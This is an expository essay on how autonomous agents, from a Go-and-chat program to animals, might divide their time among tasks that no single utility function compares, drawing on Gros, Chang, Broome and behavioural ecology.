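# How an autonomous agent can divide its time among tasks that no single utility function compares

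## The problem of deciding what to do next

Task selection is the problem of how an agent with several abilities decides which one to use next. People face it whenever they have a free afternoon, and a machine faces it once no operator assigns its tasks one at a time. If the same measure applies to every option, the agent can work out which option scores highest. The problem is harder when the options differ so much in kind that no single measure seems to cover them all. Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, has written about this harder case since 2009.

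Gros (2019), in *A generic framework for task selection driven by synthetic emotions*, describes a program that can connect to a Go server or a chess server, queue for an opponent and play. The program must choose between the servers itself. It could track how often it wins at each game and alternate between them to improve at both. Gros then connects the program to a chat room, where people send in chess positions and the program replies with possible moves and the chances of winning. Gros expects that a rule based on win rates would most probably stop working at this point, because a chat session has no winner.

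The program needs no new ability for the chat room, since it can analyse a position with the same machinery that it uses to play, but doing well there means something different. If a designer extended the rule by scoring each chat session on, say, the number of questions the program answered, she would still have to decide how many answers make up for a lost game. She would have to make a similar decision for every further activity, which is why Gros asks for a selection rule that can take in a new kind of activity with little extra work.

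### Episodes and hours

An activity is something the agent can choose to do, such as playing Go, playing chess, or answering questions in the chat room. An episode is one complete run of an activity, such as a single game. The agent picks an activity, completes one episode of it, and then picks again. The selection probability of Go is the fraction of all episodes that are games of Go, while its time share is the fraction of the agent's time spent on Go.

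Selection probability and time share come apart whenever episodes differ in length. Suppose that a game of Go lasts 60 minutes and a chat session 10, and that the agent chooses each equally often. One game and one chat together take 70 minutes, of which Go takes 60, so Go fills 86% of the agent's time although it makes up only half of the episodes. To give the two activities equal hours, the agent would have to choose the chat room six times as often as the Go server. In general, if activity $a$ has selection probability $q_a$ and its episodes last $d_a$ minutes on average, its time share is

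$$t_a = \frac{q_a d_a}{\sum_b q_b d_b},$$

where the sum runs over all the activities.

An instruction such as "divide yourself evenly between Go and chat" is ambiguous because it could mean equal numbers of episodes or equal hours. The literature sometimes fails to distinguish the two. Gros calls his subject time allocation, but his equations adjust the probability of selecting each task and do not include the length of an episode.

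### How a utility function would settle the question

Decision theory has a standard tool for choices of this sort. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure; most contemporary decision theorists read them as a measure of what the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome its choice will bring, it weights each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the act:

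$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Expected utility theory tells the agent to choose the act for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

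If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The theory therefore needs a utility function that records the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

An agent with a single utility function could easily choose among the three servers. Leaving chess aside, suppose a win at Go has a utility of 10, a loss 0 and a chat session 2, and the agent wins half its Go games. A game of Go then has an expected utility of 5, more than twice that of a chat. But the game takes an hour, in which the agent could hold six chats with a total utility of 12. If its time is limited, it should go to the chat room.

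The agent should also keep chatting. As long as the utilities and the odds do not change, the option with the highest expected utility will be the same every hour, so the agent has no reason to play Go again. Gros likewise observes that programs that only collect reward pick the most advantageous option once they have explored the options well enough. A designer who wants variety must write it into the utility function, for instance by making each consecutive chat count for a little less than the one before.

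All of this is arithmetic once the numbers 10 and 2 are set. Setting them means deciding that one won game of Go is worth five chat sessions, and the theory does not explain where that exchange rate comes from. A single utility function would rank every pair of activities on a common scale, which the agent in Gros's example lacks. Larger choices raise the same difficulty. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, although assigning utilities to the two lives forces a comparison. A companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences.

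### Three problems that look similar

Several well-studied problems also concern what an agent should do next, and it is easy to assume that their solutions carry over.

Scheduling is one of them. A scheduler receives a list of jobs, often with a value and a deadline for each, and looks for a good order or a good distribution over machines. Pattie Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994), gives the example of a network of computers that must share processing jobs so as to minimise the average time a job takes. The Enterprise system, which Thomas Malone and colleagues built for this purpose, has no central scheduler. A machine with a new job requests bids from the others, which reply with estimated completion times, and the job goes to the best bid. Each machine operates independently, and a user can withdraw one at any time without disrupting the rest. But the system's designers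 fixed in advance what a better allocation would be, and any two bids can be compared because each is a length of time, whereas the agent with the three servers has no such measure.

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machine arms, each of which pays out at a rate unknown to her. She must divide her pulls between the arm that has done best so far (exploitation) and arms that might turn out to do better (exploration). The payouts are all in the same currency, so with enough pulls she will learn which arm is best. But an agent choosing between Go and chat could know its exact chance of winning and exactly how many questions it will answer, and still have no way to rank the two. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, doubts for this reason that a single money-like credit, as in the bandit problem, could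 explain why people choose to study, visit a friend or go for a swim. Real agents will often face both difficulties together, since they must also find out what a new activity is like, and Gros allows for some exploration in his scheme.

Finally, the agent must decide how to carry out the task it has picked. In a game of Go, a program can use its chance of winning as a utility function and search for moves that increase it. Gros treats choosing a task and completing it as qualitatively different problems, and regards the program's playing strength as a minor matter in deciding whether to play.

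Choosing an activity is not always clearly separate from performing it. In an earlier paper, *Emotional control*, Gros (2011) points out that a chess player normally tries to win, but a parent playing against a son or daughter may try to lose without making it obvious. The two games are the same activity with opposite utility functions. Choosing what to do therefore includes choosing what to aim for, at least where one activity can serve several aims.

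### From animal behaviour to the motivational problem

Researchers in animal behaviour studied a version of this problem before anyone studied it in Go programs. An animal has conflicting needs, such as food and safety, and can usually attend to only one at a time. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence later took up the problem as "action selection", and Maes, then at the MIT Media Laboratory, surveyed the field in 1994. She defined the problem as choosing the next action that best achieves an agent's goals, given that the agent has several goals that vary over time, a repertoire of actions, and sensor data about its surroundings.

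She contrasted autonomous agents with the artificial intelligence of the preceding decades, which had mostly worked on one problem at a time, posed by a human operator. An autonomous agent has to decide for itself which problem to work on next. One of her examples is a robot that must watch over a set of offices and keep its battery charged. Some of the designs she reviewed borrowed from the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen and arranged behaviour in a hierarchy, with broad modes of activity at the top and primitive actions at the bottom. The choice among Go, chess and chat belongs at the top of such a hierarchy, far above the choice of the next move on the board.

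Maes asked for choices that were good enough rather than optimal. She thought that an agent could in theory compute the best policy if its goals were fixed and its environment well behaved, but that most real agents lack the time, memory and information to do so. A robot chooses well enough if it finds the recharging station before its battery dies and still makes enough progress with the offices. This standard is sensible for the robot because its two goals are linked: a flat battery also ends the patrol. The standard is less helpful when goals are not linked. An agent could neglect the chat room for a month without losing a single game of Go, so somebody would have to choose thresholds for "enough" progress on each. Maes listed the nature of goals among the open problems, since there had been very little research on where goals come from, how they change and how they interact.

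Gros approached the same gap from neuroscience and dynamical systems theory. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) gives the name "motivational problem" to the question of what a living being, or a comparably independent machine, is to do at any given moment. His example is a soccer robot at the RoboCup tournament. The robot is autonomous in the sense that it tracks the ball and the other players and computes its responses without a human controller. But it never considers doing anything other than playing soccer, and it plays until the match ends or its battery fails. Gros complained that most traditional research in artificial intelligence had set the problem aside on the assumption that human supervisors could conveniently supply the goals.

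He also made the stronger claim that reasoning can only serve goals set by instinct and emotion, and can never select the primary goals themselves. His argument is largely biological. Evolution gave animals emotional control, and he knew of no other route for artificial systems. That is a reason to study how animals make this choice, but it doesn't show that no other mechanism could make it.

Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, divided the question of what to do next by time scale. Drives such as hunger keep an animal alive from day to day, while emotions steer it towards behaviour that benefits it, if at all, only over a lifetime. A well-fed animal that explores out of boredom, for example, may find a shelter for the next winter. In 2011 he recast the question as the "fundamental time allocation problem" of what to do over the course of the day when the options are as different as foraging,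 socialising, resting and exploring. He also doubted that anyone could formulate one overall utility function for such a general agent, let alone compute with it in real time.

In the 2011 paper, Gros warned about the engineering shortcut of collecting a large bank of specialised programs and adding a layer that switches between them. He called such a layer a placebo for the motivational problem, because it would match programs to problems that human users supply and generate no goals of its own. He granted that for most commercial purposes this is all anyone wants.

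The Go, chess and chat example of 2019, to which Gros returned in 2021, makes the question simple enough to express in equations but loses some of the original ambition. The program decides for itself when to play and when to chat, which is more than the switching layer does, but it chooses from activities its designer listed and does not invent new ones. The example isolates the difficulty of comparison, because the agent knows its options and can carry out each of them but still needs a basis for dividing its time among them.

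Two families of methods can divide an agent's time among tasks that no single utility function compares. Multi-objective optimisation gives each objective its own utility function and looks for a good division of the limited time, usually one in which no objective could gain without another losing. Stationarity-based schemes, of which Gros's is the main example, set a target for how often the agent should find its episodes satisfying, challenging or boring. They then adjust the probability of selecting each task until the agent's long-run experience is as close to that target as possible. Gros regards the two approaches as compatible, and a designer may use both in one agent.

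## What it means that tasks have no common scale

Gros designed his 2019 scheme for agents without an "overarching credit assignment scheme", his term for a common scale. An agent could lack a common scale for four reasons. It may not yet have learned what its options are worth. It may have the information but too little time or computing power to work out the values. Its designer may never have specified what counts as doing well at some of the tasks. Or the options may have no ranking, because neither is better and they are not equally good. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with another.

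### Unknown, intractable, unspecified and incomparable

Suppose the people who run the servers pay the program 10 credits for each game of Go it wins and 1 credit for each question it answers, and an hour allows one game or six questions. Credits then provide a common scale. If the program's chance of winning is $p$, an hour of Go is worth $10p$ credits on average and an hour of chat is worth 6, so Go is the better choice when $p$ is above 0.6. A program that has just joined the Go server does not know $p$, but after 100 games its estimate will have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to choose between the tasks unless $p$ is close to 0.6. The program only lacks information, which it can get by exploring, as in the bandit problem.

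Exploration does not help when values are intractable, meaning that the agent has the information to work them out but not the means. The agent has to approximate them instead. In chess, the rules determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. No computer can search far enough to find the answer for most positions with many pieces on the board, so chess programs use estimates. Gros describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games, uses part of its neural network to estimate the chance of winning from a given position.

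In Gros's chat room, nobody has specified what makes a session good, so the program could hold a thousand sessions without learning how to score one, and a faster computer would not help. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, nothing is simply better than something else; it is better with respect to some "covering consideration", such as beauty or financial security. Some considerations do not fit the things being compared, as when tastiness, in her example, gives no way to compare the number four with a dream. Win rates similarly do not apply to chat sessions.

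The remedy is for somebody to decide what matters and how much. Chang finds a hint of this in Aristotle, who denied that money could measure all value but thought a stipulated currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. But a list of what matters is not enough. Chang imagines an emergency-room doctor who could spend 20 hours a day saving lives but works 16, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Anyone who ranked human life above fine food in the abstract would have to conclude that she had misjudged their importance. Chang thinks she has not, because what matters in a lived life is a balance of several values. A designer likewise has to say how skill at Go and helpfulness in the chat room combine, not only that she cares about both.

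The remaining possibility is that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's standard example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. She might know everything about both careers, be clear about what she wants from a career, and have unlimited time to think, and still be right that neither is better. If so, research and computation cannot produce a ranking. A designer in her position could still assign each option a number, but the numbers would add a preference she did not have before. An agent with incomparable options needs a way to choose without a ranking.

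Unspecified values and incomparable options can look the same in a program's code. Suppose a designer has left chat sessions unscored. She may have a definite view of what they are worth but have forgotten to enter it, in which case asking her is enough. Or she may have thought hard about what they are worth and still have no definite view.

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers, whereas Chang keeps it for values that share no unit of measurement. The difference matters because options without a common unit may still have an order. An agent might know that one game of Go is better than one ten-minute chat but not by how much. It would then not know whether the game is better than the six chats that would fit into the same hour.

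The word "incommensurability" comes from a case in which a common scale was found later. The Pythagoreans discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side is not a ratio of whole numbers, which contradicted their belief that whole numbers could express everything. Chang observes that this first supposed instance of incommensurability was not a true one, because rational and irrational numbers both fit on the scale of real numbers. Someone who fails to find a common scale may have considered too few scales.

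### Gros's argument from complexity

Gros's reasons for thinking that an agent cannot simply maximise one utility function are mostly about computation. He developed them in papers of 2010, 2011 and 2021. Put together, they make an argument with four steps:

1. To compare activities as different as foraging and socialising, an agent would have to know how each affects its utility over its whole life.
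2. To know that, it would have to forecast a complex environment far ahead, with little information, computing power and time.
3. Forecasts of this kind are too hard, so the agent cannot maximise its lifelong utility directly.
4. It therefore needs another control system, and emotions are the one that evolution produced.

On the first step, Gros took the lifelong utility in 2010 to be something like an animal's number of offspring. Whether the animal should look for food or for company this afternoon depends on how each would change that total. In 2021 he described the direct method as calculating the best course of action at every moment while discounting all future rewards. In the usual notation, the agent would look for the policy $\pi$ (a rule that says what to do in each circumstance) with the highest value of

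$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in period $k$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Gros illustrated the shortage of resources with a palaeolithic tribe looking for a place to settle. To maximise utility, the tribe would have to estimate how much game it could hunt over the coming months, how many roots and vegetables it could gather, how likely a forest fire was, and so on. It lacks the resources for such a survey, so its members instead walk towards places that look welcoming, such as a savannah with patches of forest or a stream with sheltering rocks. They can judge this quickly from a small part of the available information, and their judgement still strongly affects how well they do in the long run.

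Gros had reason to think that better computers would not remove the difficulty. In 2011 he wrote that prediction and the acquisition of information are in general NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly without the running time growing extremely fast as the instances get larger. He cited results on learning Bayesian networks, reconstructing metabolic networks and minimising decision trees.

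His other reason, in the 2021 paper, was what he calls complexity barriers. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so predicting further ahead takes more and more resources. If an error doubles every two days, extending a forecast by 20 days requires starting data about 1,000 times as accurate. Societies create another barrier because their members try to predict one another, so everyone has to get cleverer to keep up.

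Gros also reported evidence against a barrier. Within a well-defined field such as language processing, the performance of neural networks follows a power law in training time, model size and amount of data, so developers can improve it without exponentially larger resources. But he noted that the computing demands of the leading systems had grown exponentially over the years, which did not surprise him because people apply these systems to increasingly complex problems. That growth might also reflect larger budgets, so it is weak evidence of a barrier.

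Even if every step is sound, the argument is only about intractable values. The tribe has a common scale, the number of descendants it would leave at each site. Hunting, gathering and the risk of fire all affect that number, but the tribe cannot calculate it. Because the argument starts from a lifelong utility, it cannot show that no such utility exists. Gros doubted that anyone could even formulate one, which would point to a problem of specification or incomparability. But the reasons he gave were scarce knowledge, hard prediction problems and limited computing power, which bear on calculating a utility function rather than writing one down.

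For the same reason, the argument does not explain the trouble with the chat room. The program has no offspring to count, and no matter how much its forecasts improved, it could not use them to calculate how many answered questions make up for a lost game.

The fourth step also has a weakness, because an agent that cannot maximise expected utility exactly may be able to approximate it. AlphaZero cannot calculate the true value of most positions, yet it plays extremely well by estimating a single quantity, its chance of winning. Chaos is less of a problem for expected utility than for exact forecasts, because an expectation can be estimated from probabilities alone. A forager can know that March is usually wet without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next March. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent has to look. If rewards are bounded and lose 10% of their weight each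 day, all the rewards after the 44th day together contribute less than 1% of the largest possible total, since $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$.

This reply does not cover an animal whose utility is its lifetime number of offspring, because such an animal cannot discount next year so heavily. Some problems are also hard even to approximate, including one that Gros cited, the minimisation of decision trees. But he has not shown that choosing between everyday activities is a problem of that sort, as his argument requires.

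His own account of emotions comes close to the reply. In 2010 he compared the emotional grounding of decisions to the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward, and in 2011 he wrote that emotional control computes "approximate solutions to the motivational problem" in real time. On this account, emotions are one way to approximate a lifelong utility. The tribe's feeling that a place looks welcoming is useful because such places tend to be good to live in. An agent could also approximate its utility by learning to estimate it from experience.

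By 2021 Gros no longer thought that most people aim to have offspring, if they ever did. He presumed instead that they aim to align their experiences with their character. If emotions approximate a lifelong utility, one can in principle measure how closely, but if aligning experience with character is itself the goal, there is no hidden utility to compare it with. The difficulty of maximising such a utility is then no longer a reason to pursue that alignment.

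### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options really are incomparable is the small-improvement argument, which Chang named and Raz used in 1986 for a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, say one with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. Raz thought it would not be, so the original careers were not equally good. This argument does not depend on limited resources.

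The argument works in the same way for the program's next hour. Let $G$ be an hour of Go against an opponent whom it has a 50% chance of beating, and let $C$ be an hour in the chat room, long enough to answer six questions. Let $G^+$ be an hour of Go against a very slightly weaker opponent, with a 52% chance of a win. The covering consideration is how good each would be as a use of the hour, in the judgement of a designer who cares both about winning and about helping people. She makes three judgements:

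1. $G$ is neither better nor worse than $C$.
2. $G^+$ is better than $G$.
3. $G^+$ is not better than $C$.

If $G$ and $C$ were equally good, anything better than $G$ would also be better than $C$. By the second judgement $G^+$ would then be better than $C$, which contradicts the third. So $G$ and $C$ are not equally good, and by the first judgement neither is better than the other.

So no utility function can represent her judgements. Any such function $u$ must have $u(G^+) > u(G)$. If $u(C)$ is lower than $u(G^+)$, then $G^+$ is better than $C$, which she denies. If $u(C)$ is at least $u(G^+)$, then it is also higher than $u(G)$, so chat is better than the original hour of Go, which she also denies. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz adds that a more complex numerical representation might still be possible, such as one that assigns each item a vector of numbers.

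The improvement has to be small, because an hour of Go that the program is certain to win may well be better than $C$. An hour spent in the Go server's queue without finding an opponent is surely worse than $C$. So a game and a conversation can be incomparable even if many other games and conversations can be clearly ranked against each other.

Options that differ in kind are not necessarily incomparable. Many philosophers have argued from the plurality of values to incomparability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that plurality does not entail incomparability. Options with several dimensions may still have a definite overall order. The small-improvement argument adds a test for particular pairs. If a designer is indifferent between two options because they are equal, a slight improvement to one should make her prefer it. If she still cannot say which is better, the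 original options were not equal.

Some economists and decision theorists noticed the same pattern in preferences long before Raz wrote about value. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In that form, the argument shows that an agent's preferences may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who takes a pragmatic view of value, holds that a judgement about which of two goods is better has no truth value if comparing them serves no practical purpose. One of her examples is choosing what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon, when it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods. Chang replies that only a small range of choices is like this. Chang's reply seems right for the program, because somebody has to design its rule for dividing its hours, and comparing the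 tasks would serve that practical purpose.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

The small-improvement argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the three judgements. The second is hard to doubt. The other two are based on how things seem to the designer when she thinks about Go and chat, and she might be mistaken.

The designer might not know the exchange rate between the tasks. Donald Regan holds that, of any two items, either one is better or they are equally good, though it can be hard to know which. Suppose a won game is worth 11.8 answered questions. Then $G$ is worth 5.9 questions on average, $C$ is worth 6, and $G^+$ is worth about 6.1. The slight improvement does make Go better than chat, but a designer with only a rough idea of the exchange rate would not notice. On this view, the tasks do have a common scale, and the program's problem is one of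 unknown values.

If a standard independent of the designer's own concerns exists, it is plausible that the tasks have a common scale and she just doesn't know it. For example, if the aim is to please the people who use the servers, a survey might show how many good answers they consider worth one good game. This explanation is less plausible when the designer's own concerns are the only standard. She already knows the program's chance of winning and the number of questions it will answer, and it is unclear what other fact about their relative importance she could be missing.

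In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang tries to rule out several explanations, including ignorance, before she reaches her own. Her argument depends on ruling out each one, and some philosophers do not accept that ignorance has been ruled out. Others, including Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, go further and argue that incomparability conflicts with how comparatives such as "better than" work.

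#### Vagueness

John Broome explains the hard cases by vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, others are clearly not, and for those in between it is indeterminate whether they are, even if we count their hairs. Broome thinks that "better than" has borderline cases too. Piggins and Salles (2007) describe his favourite example, in which he arranges churches in a chain by how impressive they are and compares each with Stonehenge. The churches at one end are less impressive than Stonehenge, those at the other end are more impressive, and for some in between it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive.

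One can build the same chain for Go and chat. Suppose the designer's concerns settle only that a won game is worth between 8 and 16 answered questions. Each exchange rate $w$ in that range is a "sharpening", a permissible way to make her vague idea precise. If the program's chance of winning is $p$, an hour of Go is worth $pw$ questions. On every sharpening, Go is better than six questions of chat when $p$ is above 0.75 and worse when $p$ is below 0.375. In between, the answer depends on the sharpening. Both $G$ (with $p = 0.5$) and $G^+$ (with $p = 0.52$) lie there, so the two-point improvement does not settle whether Go is better than chat, although $G^+$ is better than $G$ on every sharpening.

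The designer's first judgement, that $G$ is neither better nor worse than $C$, is then not true. On every sharpening except $w = 12$, one of them is better, but it is indeterminate which. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, contrasts Raz's account with Broome's. For Raz, it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equal, whereas for Broome the relation is indeterminate. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the small improvement argument does not establish incomparability in the strict sense, because it cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy.

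Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that $y$ is better than $x$, and not false that $x$ is better than $y$, then $x$ is better than $y$. Suppose that some hours of Go are strictly incomparable with $C$, and that the boundary between them and the clearly better hours further up the chain is vague. Then there is an hour of Go at that boundary for which it is false that chat is better, but indeterminate whether Go is. The collapsing principle implies that Go is better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. A zone of strict incomparability therefore cannot have vague boundaries, and sharp ones are implausible.

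Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they weaken Broome's argument. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also questions whether vagueness excludes the alternative, and presents a formal model that allows both. However, the vagueness reading doesn't depend on Broome's principle. Its defenders can also argue that it is simpler, because everybody accepts that words such as "better" have borderline cases, and if that explains the examples, a special kind of value relation is unnecessary.

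#### Chang's objections and parity

One of Chang's two objections in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* concerns settling a case by fiat. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But if we stipulate that a career in investment banking is better than one in interior design, the question of how the careers compare remains open. Chang calls this open question a "resolutional remainder". Some of her opponents attribute it to the anxiety of high-stakes choices. She replies with the example of a schoolteacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, yet an arbitrary verdict still leaves the question open.

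The designer can set $w = 12$ in the program's code, which gives the program a common scale. If Chang is right, this determines what the program will do but does not settle whether an hour of Go is as good as an hour of chat.

Her other objection concerns a series of choices. Someone turns down banking for design, then turns down design for a banking job identical to the first but without the year-end bonus, and so ends up with a worse job than one she could have had. Decision theorists discuss similar sequences as money pumps. In the program's case, the sequence would be to give up $G^+$ for $C$ and then $C$ for $G$. The first exchange makes sense only if $0.52w$ is at most 6, which means $w$ is at most about 11.5, while the second requires $w$ to be at least 12. Since no sharpening supports both, a defender of vagueness has to say that there was a mistake somewhere. Chang thinks there need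 not be one. She argues that if every pair of options had an obvious ranking, reason would settle each choice of career or spouse, and people would have no room to direct their own lives. In her view, hard cases leave them free to change course, even if they end up worse off in some way.

The second objection depends on a view of human agency that a designer need not share. A person who leaves banking may be finding out who she wants to be, but a program that trades a good hour of Go for a slightly worse one is simply worse off. Its designer would probably want a rule that prevents the trade.

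Chang's own explanation, in *The possibility of parity* (2002), is a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". She accepts all three judgements in the small-improvement argument, and so accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal. But she holds that they are still comparable, meaning that some positive relation holds between them. Her further argument for this compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could start with Michelangelo and end with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, every sculptor in the series is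 comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo, and since neither man is more creative and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

Chang's reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's series exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang replies that for two things to be comparable just means that one of the particular relations holds between them, so comparability could be vague only if one of those relations were. This reply is weak against someone who already believes that "better than" is vague. The case for parity as a distinct relation is therefore less secure than the case that the designer's options are not precisely equal, which Chang and Broome can both accept.

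#### What each reading permits the agent to do

The readings differ mainly in what they allow an agent to do. If the designer is ignorant of a ranking that exists, she should look for it as long as the search is worth the effort. If the ranking is vague, she can pick one permissible exchange rate and keep to it. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks the agent may rationally choose either, but if they are strictly incomparable, she thinks no choice can be rationally justified. The economist Amartya Sen proposes a weaker requirement, maximisation, under which a choice is justified as long as no available alternative is better, so an agent may choose either of two incomparable options.

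A rule that permits either option does not determine how often an agent should choose each. Under Sen's rule, the program could play Go every hour for a year, or switch to the chat room every second hour, without making an unjustified choice. A designer who wants a particular division of the program's time has to find a reason for it outside the rule.

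## Whether animals and AI agents have a common scale

The choices between law and music and between Go and chat are thought experiments, and a real agent might never face options that it cannot rank. Animals, for instance, choose between food, water and shelter without visible trouble, but Markovic and Gros (2010), in *Self-organized chaos through polyhomeostatic optimization*, suggest that they do this without a common scale. In their view, an animal's behaviour over intermediate time scales may aim at a distribution of different rewards, not only at the largest total of one. They call this polyhomeostasis because it regulates behaviour towards a target distribution, whereas homeostasis keeps one quantity, such as blood sugar, near a target value.

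Markovic and Gros mention animals only as an example in their introduction, and their results come from simulated neurons. The claim therefore needs evidence from animals, and it is not obvious which observations would provide it.

### Seeking a mix of rewards

An animal that eats, drinks and hides every day may still value all three on a common scale, because food could matter less to it after a meal. A more informative test is to change how much reward an activity yields. If berries become twice as plentiful, so that a minute of foraging yields twice as much food, an animal that wants a fixed mix of food, water and shelter needs to spend less of its day foraging. An animal that adds up rewards on one scale may forage more because each minute yields more food, or less if extra food soon becomes worth little to it. The mix of rewards would have to stay roughly the same through many such changes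 to support Markovic and Gros.

Even then, the animal might be maximising a single number. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, simulates a mink that would ideally rest for half of its time. If $b$ is the fraction of time it spends resting, Grafen multiplies the mink's utility by

$$u(b) = 4b(1-b),$$

which is 1 when $b$ is one half and 0 when the mink rests always or never. This mink has a target for its time and a utility function as well. The same construction works for any target distribution, since the distance from the target is itself a number that an animal could minimise.

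So the claim makes most sense as one about activities. An animal that seeks a mix of activities has no fixed value for a meal or an hour in its burrow, because which is better depends on what it has done lately. It could still rank any two mixes by how close they come to its target.

### The common-currency hypothesis

Many behavioural ecologists hold that animals compare their options in a common currency. In *The common currency for behavioral decisions* (1986), John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued that this currency is fitness. They valued each action by its effect on the animal's expected future reproduction, given the animal's present state, such as its energy reserves.

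Suppose a small bird can expect four more offspring if it survives the day. An hour of feeding in the open carries a 1% risk that a hawk will kill it, which lowers its expected offspring by 0.04. If the bird is hungry and the food lowers its risk of starving by 2 percentage points, the food adds 0.08 expected offspring and the bird should feed. If it has already eaten and the food lowers the risk by only half a point, the food adds only 0.02 and the bird should hide. Food and safety can thus be compared on one scale, expected offspring, and the bird divides its day between them because its state keeps changing.

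The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed a different currency in *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992). He argued that a person or animal that is both cold and hungry decides which need to meet first by maximising pleasure. People can rate how pleasant something is, but for animals Cabanac relied on their choices.

McNamara and Houston's currency measures how well an action serves reproduction, whether or not anything in the animal keeps track of it. Grafen points out that researchers using models of this type usually assume what the animal maximises and then ask how its behaviour achieves it. He adds that in an artificial environment, such as a farm that controls breeding, the quantity an animal maximises may differ greatly from fitness. A good fit between such a model and a bird's behaviour would show that the behaviour suits reproduction, but not that the bird itself ranks its options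 on one scale.

Cabanac's proposal is closer to the question because it concerns the mechanism of choice. But if an experimenter measures an animal's pleasure by its choices, then the animal chooses what pleases it most by definition. The hypothesis has empirical content only if a scale fitted to some choices also predicts others.

One could test whether an animal has a common scale by measuring two goods against a third thing. Suppose a rat will put up with up to four minutes of cold for a food pellet and up to eight for a session on a running wheel. Eight minutes of cold are worse than four, so on a common scale the wheel is worth more, and the rat should choose it over the pellet when offered both. If predictions like this failed repeatedly for a rat in the same state, that would count against the hypothesis. If they succeeded, the next step would be the small-improvement test. Once the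 rat chooses the wheel and some number of pellets equally often, a slightly larger helping of food should make it choose the food more often. Animals choose somewhat erratically, so detecting the shift could take a great many trials.

### Why divided time is weak evidence

*Some Work and Some Play* (Niyogi, Shizgal and Dayan, 2014) models how an animal that maximises utility could divide its time between work and leisure. The model simplifies an experiment in which a rat must hold down a lever for a set total time, called the price, to earn a pulse of rewarding brain stimulation. Between bouts of work, the rat is free to rest, groom or explore. The stimulation does not satiate, so satiety cannot explain the rat's breaks. When the payoff is intermediate, rats take almost all their leisure just after a reward and then work without a break until the next one.

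In the model, the rat always works for the whole price $P$ and receives a reward worth $R$. It then chooses how long to spend at leisure. If a bout of leisure lasts $\tau$ seconds and is worth $C(\tau)$, the average utility per second is

$$\rho = \frac{R + \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]}{P + \mathbb{E}[\tau]}.$$

If a rat must work 10 seconds for a reward worth 10, work yields 1 per second. If every second of leisure is worth 0.5, any break lowers the average, so the rat should work all the time. If every second of leisure is worth 1.5, it should never work. Real rats divide their time between work and leisure, and the share they spend working changes smoothly as the experimenter varies the reward and the required work time.

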